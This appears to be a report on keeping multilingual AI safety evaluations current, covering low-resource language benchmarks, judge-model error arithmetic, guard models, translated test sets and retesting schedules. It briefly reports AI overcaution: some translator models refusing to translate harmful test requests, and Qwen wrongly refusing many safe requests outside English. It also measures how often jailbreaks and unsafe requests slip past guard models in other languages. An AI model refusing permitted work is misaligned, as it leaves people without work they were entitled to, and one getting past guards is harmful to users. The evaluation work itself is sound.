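GSMA released the benchmark without results for individual models. When such results appear, they will favour models that were not targets of the competition, because the organisers kept only attacks that worked. The original targets should therefore fail most of the tests, while a newer model may score better because participants did not design the attacks against it, even if it is no safer in general. The judge models also affected which attacks were kept. If they misclassified Akan answers, for example, they may have discarded attacks that worked.

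*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 requests in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers. The requests cover 11 subjects, including self-harm, radicalisation and dangerous health advice. An annotator wrote them directly in Albanian, so they avoid translation errors. They are short, averaging 8.7 tokens, and resemble ordinary messages to a chatbot.

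The requests are all in Standard Albanian, although people often express harmful ideas in slang or in the Gheg and Tosk dialects. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the test may therefore understate the risk. Their proposed scoring uses only two labels, safe and unsafe, so a model with poor Albanian could still score well, as Qwen did in Hausa.

The paper explains how to test a model but reports no results, so neither release gives evaluators a baseline for comparing later models. Researchers must request the Albanian data, and this requirement makes the data harder to use but may keep it out of training data for longer.

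### The institutes' joint tests

NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, compared human and automatic scoring of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, which is reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full English set had 699 requests about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). A third model judged the answers, and then speakers of each language labelled them.

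The human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over the languages. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. The table shows how often the judge and the annotators disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
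| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

In Japanese, the judge's rate of disagreement with human labels was larger than the typical safety gap between languages. Without those labels, the institutes could not have told whether a 10-point gap came from the tested model or from the judge.

The amount of text in a language does not explain these differences. Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili (Swahili) but also much more disagreement. Annotators in different countries may have applied the rules more or less strictly, and most languages had few annotators. The Cantonese test left out the jailbreaking requests, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

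The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the sample needed. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, and the annotator rejected it. The judge made similar mistakes in English, so a judge with better Japanese would not necessarily avoid them.

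Some requests that were harmful in one country were not harmful in another. Canada's institute handled the Cantonese tests and applied Canadian law. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong.

The network's next joint test covered AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the test included English and eight other languages and used two judge models instead of one. Onuoha and colleagues report that the judges differed most from people in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. In the earlier test, Kiswahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement. The tasks and judges had changed, so good agreement on one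 kind of test does not show that a judge is generally reliable in Kiswahili.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili answers in the first of these tests but did not choose the models or the measures. The paper found no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the evaluation. Kenya could still repeat it, because both models are open and the requests are public, but it would need its own computing power and staff.

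### How judge errors change a score

M-GATE's judges only had to compare English sentences with each other. A safety judge usually has to read the Hausa answer itself. If p is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. An older judge correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 (5%), giving a harmful response rate of 10.5%. This is close to the true rate of 10% only because the 45 false alarms roughly offset the 40 harmful answers it missed. An improved judge correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 18 (2%), so the measured rate rises to 11.3% even though the tested model has not changed.

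The errors no longer cancel when the true rate is much higher or lower:

| True harmful response rate | Older judge reports | Improved judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 29.9% |

The older judge also understates changes in the model. When the true rate rises by 20 points, from 10% to 30%, the judge's figure rises by only 11 points. An evaluator who used it to track a model as it learned Hausa would see little more than half of any increase in harm.

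The same arithmetic applies when one judge works better in some languages than in others. If it performs like the improved judge in English and like the older one in Hausa, a model with a true rate of 30% in both languages will seem about 8 points safer in Hausa.

### How well do judges agree with people?

The simplest check on a judge is the share of answers on which it agrees with human annotators. But when most answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will also agree with people most of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

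κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example with a true rate of 10%, the older judge has a kappa of only 0.54, even though it labels 91.5% of answers correctly. The improved judge labels 97.7% correctly and has a kappa of 0.88.

Some judges do well outside English. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the kappa between the judge's and the annotators' safe/unsafe labels was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers in South Asian languages and got an average kappa of about 0.64. It used four labels, including "ambiguous", which gives more room for disagreement. In both studies the annotators followed nearly the same instructions as the judge,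 so high agreement shows that the judge applied those rules much as people did. People working from other rules might label the answers differently.

Reliability was much lower in Hausa, where Onuoha and colleagues report that TukaBench's judge matched human labels 69.4% of the time. If people and the judge each labeled half the answers harmful, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and the kappa would be about 0.39.

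Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency across languages rather than agreement with people. They gave judge models the same material in 25 languages and measured how well the verdicts matched, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. The average kappa was about 0.3. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but it reached only 0.54 on yes-or-no verdicts about summaries and 0.32 when grading answers to reading questions. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, did no better. These judges are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

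A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that a judge was right 74.5% of the time on a story completion test, where its consistency was only 0.24. On a knowledge test, the same judge was right only 56.2% of the time, although its consistency was 0.55. An evaluator who chose a judge for its consistency alone could pick the less accurate one.

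Many researchers do not check their judges in the languages they test. In a major archive of language research, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Three of the four papers on safety or toxicity reported no such check. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of judge models, so a weakness in that family could affect all their results.

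Human labels can be unreliable too. Only 6 of the 25 language samples that Onuoha and colleagues audited had a published figure for agreement between annotators in that language. In a dataset of hateful speech from Kenya, agreement was low (kappa 0.13), even though the annotators were local fact-checkers. They had to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, and those categories may not match distinctions that Swahili speakers make. If people agree this little, a judge's low agreement with them is weak evidence that it knows Swahili poorly.

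### Guard models

A company may also run a guard model, which blocks requests or answers that it classifies as unsafe. An outside evaluator then measures the two models together. If the guard checks requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the main model, then

harmful answers reaching users = model's harmful response rate × (1 − guard's detection rate)

*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) measures how detection rates for unsafe requests vary between English and nine Southeast Asian languages. It compares Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation tool with its own guard, a fine-tuned version of SeaLLM, which is a model for the region's languages. The table gives the share of unsafe requests that the two existing guards detected.

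| Guard | Unsafe requests in English | Unsafe requests across languages | Jailbreaks across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% | 50% | 41% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60% | 29% | 22% |

Suppose a model would answer 20 of every 100 harmful requests, whether in English or in the Southeast Asian languages. If OpenAI's tool screened the requests first, about 8 harmful answers would get through in English and 14 across the Southeast Asian languages. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because the model may also be more likely to answer the requests that the tool misses.

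SEALGuard detected 97% of unsafe requests, but this probably overstates its advantage. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Shan and Yang trained and tested it on the same collection. Even if the test requests were new to it, it had learned that collection's categories and style. It also did far better than Llama Guard did in English, so knowledge of Southeast Asian languages can explain only part of the gain.

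A company can replace a guard without changing the model behind it. If a service switched from OpenAI's tool to a guard that detected 97% of unsafe requests, harmful answers in the example would fall from about 14 per 100 requests to fewer than 1. Anyone who tested only the finished service might conclude that the model had become safer.

### Translated requests

Translation can change a test before any model is tested on it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, October 2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages, including Bengali, Persian and Turkish.

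In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the first automatic checks. In early trials, some translators refused to translate harmful requests, and others left out parts of conversations. Al Sahili and colleagues retried the failed translations until only four remained. An evaluator who discarded the failed translations instead might remove the most dangerous requests and make the test easier.

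The checks missed other failures. Al Sahili and colleagues later found that 1.2% of the translated items were still in English, and that the share was 3.6% in XSTest, the test for over-refusal. They excluded these items, which would otherwise have pulled each language's score towards the English one.

To check whether translation changed the meaning of requests, Gemma 3 12B labeled each version of a request as harmful or benign without access to the others. Of the requests it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% benign in translation. Some of these label changes must be the model's errors, because it matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English requests. It matched them on 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language. When given each translation alongside the English, the same model rated 99.6% as faithful. No bilingual person has verified the translations,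 so the true share of altered requests could be from under 1% to several percent.

Errors on this scale cannot fully explain the largest differences between languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest requests in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. The judge labelled 7.1% of harmful requests benign after translation into Turkish. Even if translation had made all of those harmless and Llama had answered every one, they would account for only about 7 points of the 28-point gap. The rest must come from Llama's behaviour or from mistakes in judging its Turkish answers.

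Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe requests about as often in most of the languages as in English, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single safety score would not have shown the difference between the two models.

None of the 11 languages is African, and most have far more text available than Hausa or Twi, so translation software is likely to make more mistakes in those two. The tests will also change as the software improves. If an evaluator retranslates the English requests with a newer version, a Hausa request that was once garbled may become clear and dangerous. A newer model would then get a harder test than an older one did, even though the English originals are the same.

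## How can evaluators keep their results current?

No evaluator can repeat a full safety test in every language after every model release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within six months, so an evaluator covering 60 languages would have needed 240 full tests to keep up with one company. Evaluators can instead run a cheap ability test on every release and save the full safety test, which needs native speakers, for languages in which something has changed.

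### What to record

Evaluators can compare a new result with an old one only if both have a complete record. NAAIMES already recommends recording the model version and numbering the versions of a test. The record also needs to include the scoring tool, the date and the settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. When Burkert and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max at its default temperature instead of 0, its translation score fell by 0.04. The drop was almost large enough for an evaluator with a tolerance of 0.05 to mistake it for a change in the model.

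The table shows what a record could contain, using invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, reasoning off, temperature 0 |
| Test | Hausa safety test, version 3, 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests |
| Scoring | Judge panel B; two Hausa speakers labelled the answers to the harmful requests |
| Date | 5 October 2026 |
| Result | 12% harmful answers, 71% refusals, 6% over-refusal |
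| Ability on the same date | 0.52 on round-trip translation |
| Retest when | The translation score moves by 0.05, or the model, guard or judge changes |

Evaluators should also keep the answers themselves, so that they can apply a better judge years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

### A cheap test on every release

Round-trip translation works well as a cheap test because adding a language requires no new sentences or native speakers. The most expensive translation run in M-GATE cost about $141 for 29 languages. At that rate, 60 languages would cost about $290, and most models are much cheaper to run.

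A small test will raise many false alarms, however. Suppose that, between two equally good models, the score on a single sentence typically differs by 0.3 in either direction. The random error in the average over n sentences is then

standard error = 0.3 / √n

With 50 sentences, the standard error is 0.042. Chance alone would then move a language's score by more than 0.05 about 24% of the time, causing about 14 false alarms in 60 languages. With 200 sentences, the standard error falls to 0.021 and the evaluator should expect only one false alarm. Collecting the extra sentences costs far less than running 13 unnecessary safety tests.

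An ability test can also miss a change in safety, as the fine-tuning experiments by Hawkins and colleagues showed. The evaluator should add a small safety screen, for example 50 harmful requests per language, scored automatically.

Such a screen detects only large changes. If the harmful response rate rises from 10% to 30%, a comparison of 50 answers before and 50 after will find a statistically significant difference about 70% of the time, assuming a perfect judge. The older judge from the previous section's example understates such a rise, so a screen using it would detect the rise only about a third of the time. A screen that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model is still safe in Hausa.

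### Events that call for a new test

Not every event requires the full safety test.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a new default reasoning setting | Ability test and safety screen in all languages |
| A product adds official support for a language | Full safety test in that language before launch |
| Someone fine-tunes the model on a new language | Full safety tests in that language and English, and a screen in the other languages |
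| A large dataset appears in a language | Ability test in that language on the next model version |
| The company replaces its guard model | Safety screen of the complete service in all languages |
| The evaluator replaces a judge | New scores for the saved answers |
| The maintainers correct a test | Old and new models on both versions of the test |
| Users report serious harm in a language | Full safety test in that language |

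Evaluators can tell from a dataset's publication where to expect a change, and they can often learn about the dataset long before then. Testing on release day would be pointless, because publishing a dataset does not alter any model already in use.

A good example is LINGUA Africa, a funding programme run by the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which supports language technology in Africa, with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. The programme opened a call for proposals in May 2026 and announced 26 winners in August, chosen from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). HapaKenya's *Masakhane Launches LINGUA Africa to Fund African Language AI* (2026) puts the grants at $50,000 to $250,000, plus cloud computing credits. The projects cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages with over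 500 million speakers, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026).

Only some of these projects will produce training data. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* lists three categories: datasets, models or tools (including benchmarks), and applications in real-world settings. A new dataset may improve later models, a new benchmark gives evaluators another test, and a new application may lead more people to use AI in a language rarely used with it before. Evaluators can ask each project for its languages and expected release dates, then keep a watch list.

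A planned dataset may take years to affect a model's abilities. Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call*, an earlier call for European languages, offers computing credits for up to two years, so some of its datasets may take that long to appear. Developers may then take years to train on them, as they did with much of the text behind AfriqueLLM. A dataset should stay on the watch list until the ability test shows a change, however many model releases that takes.

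### Private items

Evaluators keep test items private to prevent contamination. Burkert and colleagues publish M-GATE's methods, prompts and results but withhold the live sentences. They release 10 to 20 unused grammar examples per language, plus some translation examples, to show what the test is like.

Testing a commercial model means sending the sentences to its developer, so keeping the file private does not keep them entirely secret. When a provider offers terms that rule out training on the sentences, Burkert and colleagues choose those terms, but they do not rotate the items, so the exposure grows with every test. The damage should be limited, because the tested models receive neither the correct answers to the grammar items nor the notes on meaning that guide the judges. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do receive those notes, because their models serve as the judges.

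Keeping a test private can hide its errors, which is a particular problem in low-resource languages. Native speakers found the errors in the Hausa and Jinghpaw parts of FLORES because the sentences were public. If FLORES had been private, researchers might still be using an almost entirely faulty Jinghpaw test. M-GATE's translation test largely avoids this problem because its source sentences are all in English, but a private safety test in Jinghpaw would not. Outsiders also cannot rerun a private test to check a score.

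For a safety test, the best compromise is probably to write all the items in the same way, publish some of them, and keep the rest private for the main score. Independent native speakers should be able to inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement. If a new model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

### Anchor items

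A test also needs new items when the old ones become too easy. In an early version of M-GATE, four strong models all scored between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, so the test could hardly distinguish them. Burkert and colleagues tried 133 harder candidate sentences and used 22 of them to replace the least informative of their 100 sentences.

Such a change makes overall scores incomparable, but an evaluator can still compare models on the anchor items, meaning those that stay the same in both versions. Suppose a test keeps 78 items and replaces 22, with these invented scores:

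| | 78 anchor items | 22 other items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old test | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| New model, new test | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The new model scores 0.08 higher on identical items, but the overall score fell by 0.02, only because the 22 new items are harder.

Anchor items are the oldest, so they have had the most time to leak. If the new model had memorised some of them, part of the 0.08 gap would come from memorisation. An evaluator can check this by also running the old model on the new items and seeing whether it trails the new model by a similar amount.

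If evaluators replace the oldest quarter of a test's items each year, no item stays in use for more than four years, and consecutive versions still share three quarters of their items. Comparisons over several years become less exact, though. If each link between consecutive versions has an independent random error of 0.02, a comparison across four links has an error of 0.02 × √4, or 0.04.

### Replacing a judge

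Judge models go out of service too. M-GATE's rules require a replacement from the same provider, and the maintainers adopt it only after checking that it agrees with the remaining judges and with the human ratings. They then rescore the saved translations with the new panel, which costs much less than translating everything again. Each panel has a version number, the old scores stay available, and the same judges score every model within a version of the leaderboard.

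When rescoring everything is impractical, Burkert and colleagues allow the offset between the panels to be measured on a smaller sample and used to correct the scores. A constant correction may work for translation, but it can fail badly for safety. In the previous section's example, the harmful response rate measured with the improved judge was 0.8 points higher than with the older one when the true rate was 10%, and 8.4 points higher when it was 30%. An evaluator who measured the offset on a fairly safe model would correct a dangerous model's score by far too little.

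If the old answers are lost, the evaluator can instead estimate the true rate from the judge's known errors. Rearranging the previous section's formula, with s as the judge's detection rate and f as its false-alarm rate, gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the older judge, s was 0.60 and f was 0.05, so a measured rate of 21.5% gives a true rate of (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 30%. The result depends heavily on s. If s could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 37%. Native speakers have to label enough harmful answers in each language to estimate that language's s precisely.

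### Building a first test in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama

Many languages have no earlier result to update. One example is Oshiwambo, a group of eight closely related Bantu varieties spoken in northern Namibia and southern Angola. Two of them, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, have a standard written form and together have about 1 to 1.5 million speakers. In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) found that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator support neither variety, and he knew of no published translation benchmark for them. His paper, dated September 2026, describes a benchmark that he plans to release by the end of the year.

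The benchmark will have 600 English items, each with a translation into both varieties:

| Origin of the English items | Number |
|---|---|
| Phrasebook-style sentences from an earlier set | 150 |
| Paraphrases of questions to Ongiini AI, a WhatsApp assistant in Namibia | 180 |
| Sentences written to test known difficulties, such as negation | 210 |
| Government, health, education, legal and news language | 60 |

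Real questions keep the test close to what Namibians ask an assistant. The team removes personal details, rewrites each question and takes at most three from any user. The translators see only the English, because a machine translation could influence their wording.

A program will assign 180 of the 600 items to a "blind" set with the same mix of lengths, subjects and difficulties as the whole test. Developers may study the other 420 while they improve their systems, and the main score will come from the blind set. This prevents developers from adjusting a prompt to suit the sentences in the blind set.

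Küpers plans to publish all 600 items with their translations, including the 180 in the blind set, which developers only promise not to look at or train on. Models trained before the release cannot have seen the published translations, so the first results may be the least contaminated the benchmark produces. Later models could be trained on the translations by accident if their training data includes text from the web. Translating another 60 items and keeping them unpublished would allow a later check, for about a tenth more translation work.

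Two translators will share the work, and both will translate the same 30 items into each variety to show how much good translations differ. If their versions score 55 chrF++ against each other, a model that scores 55 against one translator's version is about as close to it as the other translator's version is. A higher score might only mean that the model happens to share that translator's style.

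Küpers expects that differences of less than about 3 chrF++ points on the benchmark will often be indistinguishable from chance. Each type of difficulty will have only about nine blind items. In early 2027, native speakers will also rate translations of 50 items.

The benchmark measures only translation, but it could show where a safety test is urgent. Küpers tried Meta's Muse Spark informally a handful of times, and it seemed to write better Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama than other models, although Meta had not announced support for either language. If the benchmark confirms this, Muse Spark may also be able to give usable answers to harmful requests in these languages, and safety evaluators should test it without waiting for Meta to announce support.

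### Who writes and owns the items

The two translators, Kaarina Shoozi and Elizabeth Hamukwaya, receive market rates for professional translation in Namibia and are credited as dataset authors. Volunteers from a group of about 40 Ongiini AI supporters rate the machine translations. Küpers acknowledges that supporters are not a neutral sample. To limit bias, the team won't tell raters which system produced a translation, and will mix in translations of known quality to identify unreliable raters.

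Volunteers are a poor choice for repeated safety tests, which involve long hours of reading disturbing material. Suppose two speakers each label 500 answers at three minutes an answer, and someone writes 100 new requests at ten minutes each. Each test then takes about 67 hours of labour, which costs about $1,700 at an assumed $25 an hour. Running 20 tests a year would cost about $33,000, which even the smallest LINGUA Africa grant would cover. Finding qualified, willing speakers may be harder than finding the money.

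Ownership determines who can maintain a test. Küpers chose an open licence that lets anyone use the Namibian dataset if they credit it, which he presents as a safeguard against companies absorbing such work without attribution. But the licence also allows companies to profit from the dataset without paying the community, and it makes contamination more likely. If speakers control a private set of test items, they can decide who uses it and charge for each evaluation, but outsiders then depend on them for access.

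### Predicting scores in untested languages

Some languages will remain untested, but evaluators can estimate their scores from those of tested languages. They can fit a formula that predicts a language's score from properties such as the amount of web text in that language, then apply it to the untested languages. To check the formula, they leave out one tested language at a time, fit the formula to the others, and compare the predicted score with the real one.

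M-GATE's data gives an idea of the likely errors. Given the correlation of 0.86 between translation scores and the logarithm of web share, the typical error of a prediction is

typical error = spread of scores × √(1 − 0.86²) ≈ spread × 0.51

The averages run from 0.29 to 0.89, so a standard deviation of 0.2 between languages is plausible. With that spread, the typical error is about 0.10, and some errors will exceed 0.20. A score that looks precise could be off by two to four times the 0.05 tolerance.

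A formula that predicts scores from web share alone must give Maltese and Kinyarwanda the same score, because their shares are equal. But GPT-5.5's scores with high reasoning for the two languages differ by 0.21, so the prediction must be wrong by at least 0.10 for one of them. Adding other properties, such as the availability of official translations, should help. However, web share is often hardest to measure for the untested languages. The formula also may not work for languages without a settled written standard, because all 30 languages in M-GATE have one.

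Safety is harder to predict than ability, because it also depends on how often a model refuses. In the earlier three-factor example, two outcomes with identical ability differed sixfold in harm. Properties of the languages alone cannot predict safety either, because which language is safer can vary by model. Llama 3.1 8B was less safe in Bengali than in Malay, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly safer in Bengali. Evaluators can use predicted ability to decide where to test next, but they should never publish a predicted safety score as a measured result.

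### A schedule for 60 languages

Suppose an evaluator covers 60 languages and can run 20 full safety tests a year. The table shows how many tests would keep every result within its period of validity. The 7-month and 42-month periods come from the M-GATE trends, and the 14-month period for the middle group is an assumption.

| Group | Languages | Period of validity | Full tests needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
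| High-resource | 15 | 42 months | 4 |
| Middle | 15 | 14 months | 13 |
| Low-resource | 30 | 7 months | 51 |
| Total | 60 | | about 69 |

The budget covers less than a third of this. The evaluator can first leave out every language whose last result is still within its period of validity, then rank the others:

priority = users × (age of last result / period of validity)

The period of validity is shorter where scores change faster, so the formula combines the number of users, the speed of change and the age of the last result. For a language with no result, the evaluator can count the age from the day the service began to support it. The following user numbers and ages are invented:

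| Language | Users | Age of last result | Period of validity | Age / period | Priority (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5,000,000 | 12 months | 42 months | 0.3 | not due |
| Hausa | 400,000 | 14 months | 7 months | 2.0 | 800 |
| Kinyarwanda | 300,000 | 21 months | 14 months | 1.5 | 450 |
| Tigrinya | 50,000 | 6 months | 2 months | 3.0 | 150 |
| Fijian | 5,000 | 21 months | 7 months | 3.0 | 15 |

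When an evaluator has a new ability score, they should divide the measured change since the last safety test, rather than the expected change, by the tolerance. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the translation score rose by 0.44 in Tigrinya and 0.04 in Kinyarwanda. With changes of that size and a tolerance of 0.05, the ratio for Tigrinya is 8.8 and its priority rises to 440. The ratio for Kinyarwanda is 0.8, so the language is no longer due for a safety test. Tigrinya moves to second, behind Hausa, assuming that the Hausa score has changed about as much as expected.

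Fijian would almost never reach the top of this list. Yet someone looking for dangerous help does not need to speak Fijian, because translation software can turn an English request into Fijian and the answer back into English. For this kind of misuse, the weakest language matters more than the one with the most users. The evaluator should therefore set some tests aside:

| Use of the budget | Per quarter | Per year |
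|---|---|---|
| Languages with the highest priority | 3 | 12 |
| Languages chosen at random from the rest | 1 | 4 |
| Reserve for unexpected events | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 20 |

The random tests also help check whether the ability test and the screen miss real problems. If a randomly chosen language has become much less safe but neither the ability test nor the screen showed a change, they missed a problem. Four random tests a year provide only a rough check. They would have a 68% chance of finding at least one missed problem within a year if there were one in a quarter of the languages, and a 34% chance if there were one in a tenth.

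Under any version of this plan, at least 40 of the 60 languages go a year without a full test. The evaluator should mark a language's results as out of date once their period of validity has passed, or as missing if the language was never tested. An average over all 60 languages would hide which results are out of date or missing.

### Official rules on reassessment

The European Union has the most detailed official rules on when developers should reassess a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets them out as part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the underlying obligations from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to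 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code also agree to run light evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, based for example on time, training computation or the number of users. They agree to carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model and again whenever they have good reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. Reasons include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, serious incidents, and evidence that earlier evaluations were inaccurate. Further training that teaches a model Tigrinya could therefore require a new assessment, as could the discovery that a judge misread Tigrinya answers, but the code's list of reasons does not mention languages separately.

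Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or another exception applies. Six months is close to the average period of validity for low-resource languages, but three times as long as the period for Tigrinya in OpenAI's models. A developer's own framework can set more frequent trigger points. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), published on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets trigger points for light and full evaluations throughout development and deployment.

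One exception in the code could let companies miss risks in low-resource languages. A company can skip some of the work, including the outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on light tests of general and dangerous abilities. Training a model on new languages can lower its English scores, as it did when Yu and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B. A large model adapted in the same way could pass an English version of these tests while becoming more capable of causing harm in Hausa. The company must also know of no other difference likely to increase the risk, but if it had never tested the model in Hausa, it might not know of one. Running the light tests in several low-resource languages would largely solve this problem.

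The code also has a narrower scope than most safety tests in low-resource languages. It requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must consider other risks, including those to public mental health, but only if they come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The code probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives bad advice to a suicidal user in Hausa, so its developer would have to decide for itself when to retest.

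The code does help outside evaluators who use private items. Companies agree not to store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. If a company keeps to this, evaluators can reuse the same anchor items on its next model with much less risk of contamination.
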